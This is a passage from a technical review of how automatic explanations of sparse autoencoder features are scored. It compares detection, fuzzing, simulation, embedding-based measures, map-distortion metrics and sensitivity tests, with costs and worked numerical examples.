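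Suppose the explanation is about the Antichrist and the Apocalypse. A window on that subject might have a log-probability of −98 after the filler and −90 after the explanation, so $v = 8$. A window about banking might go from −99 to −100, so $v = -1$. A good explanation gives higher values to activating windows than to non-activating ones. The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen activating window has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless explanation and 1 for a perfect ranking.

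In principle, surprisal scoring catches explanations that sound relevant but carry little information about the text. For example, knowing that a passage contains linking verbs hardly helps to predict it. For the same reason, the method also penalises correct explanations of features that fire on common words. Paulo and colleagues think their current set-up needs improvement.

### What the tasks cost and how far they agree

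Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring one explanation on 100 windows. The last two columns give the price for 100,000 features.

| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

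Most of the input (11,900 of the 17,000 tokens for detection) is repeated instructions, which some providers can store and reuse at a discount. The paper gives no figure for surprisal, which produces no output but requires the scorer to process every window twice.

Even the cheaper tasks cost far more than writing the explanations. At these prices, detection costs $5,880 per million features, roughly 30 times the estimated $200 for generating a million explanations. A project with a limited budget could explain every feature but score only a sample.

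The tasks also measure different things. Across 800 explanations, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but detection and simulation correlated at only 0.44. This makes sense because fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens, while detection depends on recognising the right text. Surprisal correlated at 0.62 with detection and 0.15 with simulation. It correlated most strongly, at 0.79, with embedding scoring, which compares the explanation and the window as vectors.

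Disagreement between scores can help show what is wrong with an explanation. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the explanation describes tokens but not their context. A high fuzzing score with a low simulation score suggests that it identifies the right phrase but not the right part of it. Running detection and fuzzing together is a sensible default because it costs about a third as much as the cheaper form of simulation.

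### Turning predictions into a score

Yes-or-no predictions fall into four groups. True positives (TP) are activating windows that the scorer accepts, and false negatives (FN) are activating windows that it rejects. False positives (FP) are non-activating windows that it accepts, and true negatives (TN) are non-activating windows that it rejects. The common statistics combine these counts in different ways:

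$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$$\text{intersection over union (IoU)} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Recall measures how often the label fits when the feature is active, which matters to someone who sees a feature fire and reads its label. Someone who uses the feature to find texts about a subject needs to know its precision, or how often the feature fires when the label fits.

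Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show what goes wrong when a test uses only one of them. In their example, a "pets" neuron fires on three of six images (a dog, a cat and another dog) but not on the other three (a bear, a monkey and a flamingo). Four candidate explanations get the scores below. The first three columns of scores come from the paper. The last two add balanced accuracy, first for the same six images and then for a set of 1,000 that includes 994 more images without animals.

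| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Balanced accuracy, 6 images | Balanced accuracy, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.998 |

Suppose a neuron activates on every image of a pet and on no others. Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every image that activates the neuron contains an animal. Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", because every image of a pet dog or cat activates the neuron. IoU gives a perfect score only to "pet".

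Balanced accuracy also picks out "pet" among the six images, but only barely among the 1,000. "Animal" is wrong about the bear, the monkey and the flamingo in both sets, but in the larger set these are 3 mistakes among 997 inactive images, so they hardly affect the average. The IoU of "animal" stays at 0.5 because IoU ignores true negatives. SAE features resemble the larger set, since each one is inactive on nearly all text.

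### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that any statistic should pass. Both start from the correct labels for a neuron, which mark the inputs that contain the concept it responds to.

The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test roughly doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. Both changes should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every statistic to run from 0 to 1, then calculate the share of neurons whose score falls by more than 0.001. A statistic passes if this share is above 90% on both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

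They tested 18 statistics. The table gives results for ten of them on real neurons, averaged over eight settings that include vision and language models. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is traced by varying the threshold for a positive prediction. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Statistic | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Verdict |
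|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fails |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fails |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 88% | 60% | fails |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | passes |

Cosine similarity also passes, but Oikarinen and colleagues have reservations about it because it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

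Most of the failures have the same cause as the "animal" result, which is that the statistic barely registers errors on rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of the inputs and the original labels are perfect. Doubling the number of positive labels turns a fraction $p/(1-p)$ of the inactive inputs into false positives, so balanced accuracy falls by

$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

When a feature fires on less than about 0.2% of inputs, balanced accuracy falls by less than 0.001, so it fails. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 however often the feature fires. Balanced accuracy is therefore reasonable for a neuron that fires on a tenth of all inputs but poor for a typical SAE feature.

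Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly identical results when they repeated the test with true superclasses of each concept, such as a broader category of animal, instead of random extra labels. Superclasses may be closer to the mistakes that explanations really make. The tests also apply to polysemantic features. If a feature fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests, an explanation that mentions only one is too narrow, and a statistic that fails the missing-labels test may not penalise it.

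Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues separately used neurons with known meanings, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, to measure how well each statistic ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale from about 0 (guessing) to 1, correlation scored 0.88, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80, AUROC 0.77 and recall 0.67. The difference between IoU and balanced accuracy is much smaller here, probably because many of the incorrect explanations described something unrelated, which is easier to detect than an explanation that is slightly too broad. Correlation may do best because it uses the strength of each activation, while IoU and F1 require a cutoff between "active" and "inactive".

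### Rare features and tests with equal numbers

High scores on detection tests are easy to misread because the tests often use equal numbers of activating and non-activating windows. The samples are balanced this way because a random one would contain almost no activating windows.

Suppose a scorer uses an explanation to predict which windows activate a feature, and accepts 90% of activating windows and 5% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is high, at $(0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925$. Now suppose the feature fires in one window in 10,000. This rate is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues put activating windows at less than 0.01% of the relevant text for each feature. A million windows would contain 100 activating ones, and the scorer would accept 90 of them. It would also accept 5% of the remaining 999,900, or 49,995. Only 90 of the 50,085 accepted windows would activate the feature, so the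 precision would be about 0.2%.

In a test with 100 windows of each kind, the same scorer would accept 90 activating windows and 5 others, and its precision would appear to be 95%. Switching to a statistic that passes the two tests wouldn't fix this. IoU would be 0.86 on the equal sample and about 0.002 on the million windows. Oikarinen and colleagues' recommendation therefore only helps if the test sample has the natural mix of windows or if the calculation corrects for the difference. The correction is simple:

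$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of all windows that activate the feature, $r$ is the share of activating windows that the scorer accepts, and $f$ is the share of other windows that it accepts. A pipeline can compute $\pi$ from the firing counts it already has.

Measuring $f$ accurately is difficult. In this example, a precision of 50% would require an $f$ of about 0.009%. If the scorer makes no mistakes on 100 non-activating windows, we can rule out only values of $f$ above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out values above 0.009% would take roughly 33,000 windows without a mistake. Detection with Llama 70B would cost about $2 per feature for that many windows, compared with 0.6 cents for 100.

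A high score on an equal sample therefore shows that the explanation helps a scorer to tell activating windows from typical other text. This is enough to compare two explanations of the same feature, if the difference between them shows up in that sample. It doesn't show that the feature usually fires on text that fits the explanation. (Some of the false positives may also be the scorer's own mistakes and not the fault of the explanation. A person who read the same explanation carefully might accept far fewer than 5%.)

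Plain accuracy on an unequal sample can be high even when the scorer misses many activating windows. Ten of the 14 windows in *SAEBench* are random, so a scorer that always answers "none" gets 10/14, or 0.71, if the feature is inactive in all ten. Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and got a mean of 0.839. A scorer that accepted only half of the activating windows and 2% of the random ones would get 0.84. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.74, so a *SAEBench* score is not directly comparable with a detection score from Paulo and colleagues.

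The *SAEBench* average is at least repeatable. Its standard deviation over Chanin's five runs was 0.004, and he calculates that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs is reliable. Scores for individual features are much noisier, because each uses 14 windows and a single wrong answer changes the score by 0.07. The average is stable only because it covers 1,000 features.

### Which examples go into the test

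The choice of activating windows determines which part of a feature's behaviour the score covers. For example, an explanation might fit every window in the top tenth of activations, 90% of those in the next tenth, and so on down to 10% in the last. Recall would be 1 if the test used only the top tenth, and 0.55 if it sampled equally from all ten groups. With no false positives, balanced accuracy would be 1 and 0.775 respectively.

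Paulo and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They gave the explainer the top examples, a random sample of activating examples, or an equal number of examples from each quantile (a band of activation strength). They then tested every explanation on ten windows from each tenth of the activation range.

| Examples given to the explainer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
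|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| By quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Explanations from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating windows than those from a wider sample, but missed more weak activations. Median scores are close, but scores for a single feature can differ much more. For the feature that fires on buffers, film buffs and Buffy, the narrow explanation from top examples scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the one from a wider sample scored 0.95 and 0.93. A test on top examples alone would probably have missed the problem, because the narrow explanation described those examples well.

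Sampling activating windows at random draws each activation strength as often as it occurs in ordinary text, so the score mostly reflects weak activations if those are the most common. Sampling by quantile guarantees some windows from every part of the range and lets a pipeline report recall separately for each part. Separate figures are more informative than a single average because a label that fits only strong activations may be good enough for someone who plans to ignore the weak ones.

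Simulation tests have traditionally combined top examples with random ones, partly to save money. Correlation passes both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on a uniform sample, but it fails when half of the inputs are top examples. The "stop" feature shows why. Suppose that one window in 500 contains "stop" and that a third of these have "don't" or "won't" before it. In a test with 25 top windows and 25 random ones, every top window would fit the explanation "the word 'stop'". Only a random window that contains "stop" without "don't" or "won't" would count against it, and about 97% of such tests wouldn't include one. In those tests, the explanation would score the same as one that mentioned the context. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in explanations with very high simulation scores.

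Detection has the same weakness when its non-activating windows are random. These windows can reveal that an explanation is too broad only if they include text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature, and such text is rare for most features. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking it from the activating windows of features with similar decoder directions. They cite earlier work in which many explanations could not distinguish between such features, so this would be a much harder test. Windows on which both features fire should be removed first, since the scorer would be right to accept them.

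A harder sample no longer represents ordinary text, so its scores are not comparable with those from random windows. Importance sampling can select informative inputs more often and correct for this by giving each one less weight in the final calculation. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) applies it to tests with human raters, using 180 inputs and three raters per neuron at around $2.20 per explanation. The expected error in the estimated correlation was still 20 to 25%, depending on how the ratings were combined.

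## Embedding measures for explanations, examples and feature maps

Detection and simulation take a lot of compute because a large language model has to read every test window. Comparing embeddings takes less. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text or image, and the neural network that computes it is called an encoder. Training moves the embeddings of related items closer together. For example, a text encoder might train on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that "how do volcanoes form" ends up near a paragraph about magma even though the two share no words. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are.

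An activation vector describes one token in its context, while an embedding summarises the whole window. Which windows get similar embeddings also depends on the encoder's training, and for most text encoders they are largely windows about the same subject. Embedding measures therefore tend to suit features about subjects better than features about single words or grammar.

### Using an explanation as a search query

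Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a search query that should find the feature's activating windows. For each feature, they embed activating windows and random non-activating ones. They also embed the explanation, preceded by an instruction to retrieve related sentences, and compute its cosine similarity to every window. The score is the AUROC, as in surprisal scoring.

Suppose three activating windows have similarities of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40 to the query, and three non-activating ones have 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. Of the nine pairs of one activating and one non-activating window, the activating window is closer to the query in eight, so the score is 8/9, or 0.89. The score depends only on the order of the similarities, so it doesn't require a threshold for what counts as a match. This is useful because a similarity of 0.45 can be high for one encoder and low for another.

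The encoder has 400 million parameters. Paulo and colleagues also tried one with 7 billion and got similar scores, though they think the effect of encoder size needs more study. Scoring an explanation on 100 windows takes about 4,000 input tokens. That comes to $50 per 100,000 features, less than a tenth of the cost of detection with Llama 70B. The savings could pay for more windows, which would cover more of the activation range.

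The method is much less accurate than those that need more compute. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.32, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing. It does separate real explanations from random ones, with median scores of 0.67 and 0.51, but Paulo and colleagues recommend it mainly for quick experiments and for finding bad explanations to rewrite.

Embedding scoring can also favour a different way of writing explanations. Explanations based on top examples did worst on fuzzing and detection but got the highest median embedding score (0.70, compared with 0.68 for examples chosen by quantile and 0.66 for random ones). They are more concise and specific, which probably makes them better search queries. A team that tuned its pipeline on embedding scores alone might therefore choose explanations that miss weaker activations.

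Two features show that the embedding score depends on whether the activating sentences share a subject with the explanation. One feature fires on words such as "plus", and its explanation is about logical operators and conjunctions. Its simulation score was 0.73 because the scorer picked out "plus" in sentences about construction costs, potato bread and an interview about Wonder Woman. Its embedding score was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, because those sentences have no subject in common with each other or with an explanation about conjunctions. The other feature's explanation is about verbs, prepositions and adverbs that indicate direction or movement. Its embedding score was 0.74 because most of the activating sentences mention motion, but its simulation score was 0.04 because the scorer chose the wrong words. The two scores also agreed only weakly overall, with a correlation of 0.28,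 while embedding scores correlated at 0.71 with detection scores.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same similarity to inspect individual windows. The tool, built for exploring features of Gemma 2 2B, ranks sampled windows by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar they are to the explanation, then plots each window by its two ranks. If the explanation is good, the windows lie near the diagonal. A window with high activation but low similarity may show something the explanation missed, while one with high similarity but low activation suggests that the explanation is too broad.

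In one demonstration, the explanation was "references to plants and plant-related topics". One window, which used "plant" to mean a factory, activated the feature strongly but had low similarity to the explanation. The feature therefore responds at least partly to the word itself. One such window would hardly change an AUROC, but it stands out on the plot.

### Comparing a feature's neighbours

*SFAL* (Semantic-Functional Alignment Scores; Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) also embeds explanations. It tests whether features with similar explanations tend to fire together, rather than comparing the explanations with windows.

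The method makes two ranked lists for each feature. One contains the features whose explanations have the most similar embeddings. The other contains the features that most often fire in the same places. To build the second list, Mercorio and colleagues divided 50,000 documents into chunks of 256 tokens, recorded which features fired in each, and computed the phi coefficient for every pair of features:

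$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{m_{1\bullet}\,m_{0\bullet}\,m_{\bullet 1}\,m_{\bullet 0}}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of chunks in which both features fire, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither fires, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one fires. The terms under the root are the numbers of chunks in which each feature fires and does not fire. If two features each fire in 10 of 1,000 chunks and fire together in 8, $\phi$ is 0.80. If they fire independently, $\phi$ is close to zero.

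The score measures how well the two lists agree, using normalised discounted cumulative gain, a standard way to grade search results. This metric gives more credit for matches near the top and divides the total by the credit for a perfect ranking. A score near 1 means that features with similar explanations also fire together.

To test the scores, four expert raters viewed 100 explanations alongside the features' top activations and rated whether each explanation was true to the feature and whether it covered all the important activations. The table shows the rank correlation between these ratings and each automatic score.

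| Score | Gemma 2 9b | Llama 3.1 8b |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SFAL, Bilingual Emb | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| SFAL, gte-Qwen2 7B | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 4B | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 8B | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 8B with a search instruction | 0.63 | 0.60 |

According to the paper's text, SFAL did better than fuzzing on Gemma with every encoder. This is true of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but SFAL with gte-Qwen2 did worse than fuzzing on the rank correlation. On Llama, SFAL at best equalled fuzzing. As in the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, a larger encoder made little difference.

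The comparison may also favour SFAL. Mercorio and colleagues chose the explanations to cover the full range of SFAL scores but did not do the same for fuzzing scores, and a wider range of values usually raises a correlation. The raters also saw only top activations, so they had no direct evidence about whether an explanation was too broad.

SFAL took two hours on one GPU, while fuzzing the Gemma features cost about $100. SFAL's advantage may shrink for larger SAEs because it compares every pair of features. Going from 16,384 features to a million would multiply the cost of fuzzing by about 61, but the number of pairs by about 3,700. Approximate search methods could avoid some of those comparisons.

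Mercorio and colleagues acknowledge that features can fire together without having similar meanings, as with a verb and its object. A correct explanation could then get a low score. Conversely, if an explainer labelled a hundred features that fire on different words in contracts as "legal text", the explanations would be nearly identical and the features would often fire in the same chunks. The explanations could all score well even though none identifies the word its feature fires on.

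### How similar a feature's examples are to each other

Embeddings can also test a feature without an explanation. If a feature has a single meaning, the inputs that activate it should resemble each other. This test measures the quality of the feature separately from the quality of its explanation, whereas a detection score combines the two.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) applies this idea to text under the name "example embedding scoring". The method uses a small encoder to distinguish activating examples from non-activating ones, which was easiest for the strongest activations. Across 56 features, the score correlated at 0.58 with detection and at 0.48 with a test in which people look for the example that doesn't belong. With so few features, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.66.

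For images, Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, define a monosemanticity score. They rescale a feature's activations so that the lowest value over all images is 0 and the highest is 1. If $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$ and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$, the score is

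$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

This measure is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature. The weights remove the need to choose how many top images to compare.

For example, take two parrots, a ruler and a car. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. A feature with activations of 1 and 0.8 on the parrots, 0.1 on the ruler and 0 on the car scores 0.75. If its activation on the ruler rises to 1, it scores 0.35. The car has no effect because its activation is 0.

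The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, $N(N-1)$, instead of the sum of the weights. This is probably a mistake, since the paper describes the score as a weighted average. With the printed formula, the two versions of the parrot feature would score 0.12 and 0.15, with the mixed one scoring higher. Sparse features could also never get close to the maximum of 1.00 that the paper reports.

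Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and computed the embeddings with DINOv2, a separate image encoder. CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01 on average. SAE features from layer 22 onward averaged between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the SAE, which is higher but still far from 1. Even in an SAE with no more features than the layer has neurons, about 90% of the features scored higher than the neurons.

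The highest score in each SAE is less informative. It reached 1.00 in the widest SAEs, but the lowest score also fell, from 0.01 to about −0.1 at most layers. One would expect both extremes from features that fire on very few images. If a feature fires on only two images, its score is the similarity of that pair, so two copies of the same photograph would give 1.00. A pipeline should remove duplicates and require a minimum number of activating images before it reports a score.

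Scores from different encoders are also not comparable. When Pach and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model as the encoder, the original neurons averaged 0.48, because that encoder gives even unrelated images a fairly high similarity. A score of 0.5, which would be excellent with DINOv2, is therefore close to the baseline with CLIP.

### The user study

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most activate one feature or neuron, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study covered 1,000 pairs of grids and had 71 participants. Each pair received three answers, and the majority decided the result.

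People agreed with the score on 79% of pairs, but the rate depended heavily on how far apart the two scores were. It was 56% when they differed by less than 0.1 and 81% when they differed by 0.3 to 0.4. For differences of 0.8 to 0.9, the main text gives 93.5% and the appendix gives 100%, on 63 pairs. The score can therefore identify clear differences between features but can't reliably rank features with similar scores.

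The study supports using the score to measure similarity among a feature's top images, but it doesn't show that the score measures monosemanticity. Participants saw only the top 16 images, so they couldn't notice a second meaning that appears at weaker activations. They were also asked about similarity, which is what the score computes. For example, a feature for the colour red might activate on a fire engine, a strawberry and a stop sign. Participants looking for similar objects could reject it, although it has a single meaning.

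### Why features for grammar and other general patterns score low

The same problem is worse for text. The sentences that contain "plus" share only that word, used as a conjunction. The encoder represents each sentence as a whole, so the embeddings of sentences about building costs and potato bread are not close together. An example-similarity score would probably rate this feature as badly as one that fires at random, even though a simple rule predicts when it fires. Features that are about outputs have the same problem if the texts that trigger them share no subject.

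No study has measured how much this lowers example-similarity scores for grammatical features, but the vision results are consistent with it. Features from layer 11 of CLIP averaged only 0.03 to 0.06. Earlier layers of vision models tend to respond more to textures and shapes, which occur in pictures of many different things. The SAEs for that layer may also have mixed more concepts, and the score can't distinguish the two explanations.

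General features also tend to score lower. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with five groups of features that match levels of biological classification, from kingdom to family. The average score rose from 0.06 in the most general group to 0.24 in the most specific. A feature that fires on all birds would have one clear meaning, but it could score lower than a feature that fires only on owls, because an owl and a penguin look less alike than two owls. Anyone who selects features by this score will therefore tend to select narrow ones.

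High scores can also mislead. If a feature fires on commas in contracts, its activating windows will be similar because they all come from contracts, and an explainer could miss the commas. One remedy would be to compare their score with that of non-activating windows from the same kind of document. If the two scores are equal, the similarity comes from the documents and gives little information about the feature.

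### Measuring how much a map distorts

A feature map reduces vectors with thousands of entries to two coordinates, so it has to distort some distances. For example, thousands of features can be almost equally far from each other in the original space, but at most three points on a plane can all be the same distance apart. Four standard measures describe this distortion, and they apply to any map, whether it is built from decoder directions or explanation embeddings.

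Trustworthiness falls when the map shows false neighbours, which are points that look close but are not close in the original space. For $n$ points and $k$ neighbours, it is

$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_i \sum_{j \in F_i} \bigl(r(i,j) - k\bigr)$$

where $F_i$ contains the points that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ on the map but not in the original space, and $r(i,j)$ is the true rank of $j$ (1 for the nearest point, 2 for the next, and so on). A false neighbour that is really far away therefore costs more than one that only just missed the list.

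Take six points, A to F, with two neighbours each. A's true neighbours are B and C, but the map shows B and F, and F is really the fifth nearest to A. The other five points keep their neighbours. The fraction before the sums is 2/60, or 1/30, and the penalty is $5 - 2 = 3$, so

$$T = 1 - \frac{3}{30} = 0.9$$

Continuity falls when a point's neighbours in the original space are missing from its neighbours on the map. It uses the same formula with the map and the original space exchanged. Here C has dropped out of A's list of neighbours on the map. If C is the third nearest to A there, continuity is $1 - 1/30$, or about 0.97.

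Neighbour overlap is the share of each point's true neighbours that are still its neighbours on the map, averaged over all points. Point A keeps one of its two neighbours and the other five points keep both, so the overlap is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. Unlike the first two measures, overlap does not depend on how far away the wrong neighbours are.

Large maps need both kinds of measure because a map can score high on trustworthiness despite many errors. On a map of 16,384 features with $k = 15$, a trustworthiness of 0.95 allows the displayed neighbours to be, on average, about 800 places too far down the true ranking. Every displayed neighbour could be false, making the overlap zero. A random arrangement of points would score about 0.5 on trustworthiness and almost zero on overlap. Overlap is more informative for a user who clicks on a feature and reads the labels around it.

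The silhouette measures whether groups are well separated. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette is close to 1 for a point well inside its cluster, about 0 for a point on a border, and negative for a point closer to another cluster. With $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, it is 0.6. For a feature map, these distances should come from the original space. UMAP often exaggerates the gaps between groups, so a silhouette computed from map coordinates can make clusters look more distinct than they are.

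Papers on feature maps rarely emphasize these measures. Hussein and colleagues report none of them for their map. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that UMAP distorts such maps, but they illustrate the distortion with examples and don't measure it.

### Distorted neighbourhoods and other ways to display them

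Yan and colleagues note that UMAP can place similar features far apart and dissimilar ones close together. They also note that thousands of overlapping points hide each other. In one of their examples, three features in Gemma 2 2B relate to music albums. Two of them are nearest neighbours in the original space, but the map misrepresents how close they are.

Their tool adds a second display, built with an algorithm called ball mapper. The algorithm chooses some features as centres and draws a ball of fixed radius around each, so that every feature is inside at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node in a graph, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. The algorithm measures distances in the original space, so it doesn't need to fit them onto a plane. The three album features share a node. Another node contains features for sugar, honey and bees, and connects the food features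 to the animal features.

The tool also reduces clutter by showing fewer features at a time. Users load a list of concepts, such as 1,448 objects in 53 categories, and the tool retrieves features whose explanations have an embedding similarity above 0.5 to one of them. Because retrieval depends on the explanations, a feature with a wrong explanation could be missing from the results or appear under the wrong concept.

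The two displays can lead to different conclusions. In the middle layers, the UMAP map of the object features had two large clusters, while the graph had several smaller ones. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence of specialisation that UMAP fails to capture. However, the tool shrinks the balls until no node has more than five features, and this limit could itself break up larger groups. Measuring neighbour overlap for the map and repeating the graph with other limits would help settle the question.

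*ConceptViz* keeps the UMAP map but lets users check what they find on it. Li and colleagues embed each explanation as 3,072 numbers, reduce these to two, and group the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far the user zooms in. Small hexagons summarise crowded areas. From the map, a user can open a feature's examples, compare activation with similarity, try new text or steer the model.

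### Why an accurate map can have false labels

None of the four measures uses the wording of the explanations. Shuffling the explanations among the features on a map of decoder directions would not move any points, so trustworthiness, continuity and overlap would stay the same. The silhouette would also stay the same if the clusters came from the directions.

On a map of explanation embeddings, a wrong explanation also puts the feature in the wrong place. If a feature fires on factories but its explanation is about botany, it will appear among the plant features, and their explanations will make the mistake look more convincing. The map could still have a trustworthiness of 1, since it would correctly show that the explanation resembles other explanations about plants.

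*ConceptViz* names each cluster with five words that are common in its explanations and less common in others, so any errors in the explanations carry over to the names. In one demonstration, a user looked for features that fire on the names of superheroes, found three in clusters labelled technical, medical and scientific, and took those labels as a sign that the features were not really about superheroes. The examples supported this for one feature, because the text that activated it most covered many unrelated subjects. The cluster name alone would have been weak evidence, because it would have been the same if the explanation were wrong.

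A map of feature directions and a map of explanations can serve as a partial check on each other. If a feature's nearest neighbours by direction all have labels about cooking but its own label is about tax law, its examples are worth checking. But Zhang and Wang found only a moderate correlation between the two kinds of similarity, so this check would also flag many correct labels.

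## Tests on new text and by intervention

Stored examples only show where a feature fired in one sample of text. A program can run the model on new text to check whether the feature also fires on similar text there. It can also change the feature's activation and compare the model's output with and without the change to see what effect the feature has.

### Writing text from the explanation

In one test, a language model writes sentences that fit the explanation, and the score is how often the feature fires on them. This catches explanations that are too broad. For example, "the word 'stop'" is too broad for the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A language model given that explanation would probably write sentences about bus stops and traffic lights, and the feature would not fire on most of them.

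The test is much worse at catching explanations that are too narrow. If the explanation were "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", every sentence that fits it would activate the feature, so the score would be perfect even though the explanation omits "won't". EleutherAI warns that generated text can miss part of what a feature responds to. The test therefore measures something like precision (how often the feature fires when the explanation fits), not recall.

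A low score is also ambiguous. The explanation could be wrong, or it could correctly describe the feature's examples while the feature fails to fire on many similar texts, as happens in absorption.

### Sensitivity

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, remove this ambiguity by leaving out the explanation. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to its activating examples. (Paulo and colleagues use the same word for an explanation's recall, which is a different quantity.)

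Tian and colleagues' program searches 2 million tokens for texts that activate the feature. It keeps 15 short extracts, each with ten tokens on either side of the active one. It chooses ten extracts for having the strongest activations and samples the other five in proportion to activation. GPT-4.1 mini then writes ten new texts like the extracts. The sensitivity score is the share of these texts that activate the feature. When Tian and colleagues added an automatic explanation to the prompt, the new texts activated the feature less often. They think this is because the explanations were sometimes too general.

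They applied the method to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Most features scored well, but sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the *SAEBench* explanation score. Of 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per feature, chance could explain a few of these low scores, but not many. If all 1,347 features truly fired on 90% of similar texts, only about two would score 0.5 or less.

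The new texts might also have been poor imitations. Human raters checked this by comparing texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it, and called only one of the 62 unrelated. The feature could still follow a narrower rule that neither the raters nor GPT-4.1 mini noticed, but a user who reads the same examples would miss that rule too and expect the feature to activate where it doesn't.

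Sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features averaged 0.92 to 0.94, and those with a million averaged 0.85 to 0.87. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in all seven SAE designs they took from *SAEBench*, including Matryoshka SAEs, whose absorption increased only slightly. At a fixed width, SAEs with more features active at once had higher sensitivity. Explanation scores generally improve with width, so choosing an SAE by explanation score alone would tend to favor one whose features miss more of the text they seem to describe.

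These averages cover only some of the features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that had fewer than 15 activating texts or that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its extracts when the surrounding text was removed. This removed 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature ones. The remaining features are probably simpler, so the real decline could be larger than reported.

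### The four scores in FADE

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines generated text, natural text and intervention in one set of scores. Each score measures a different aspect of how well an explanation matches its feature.

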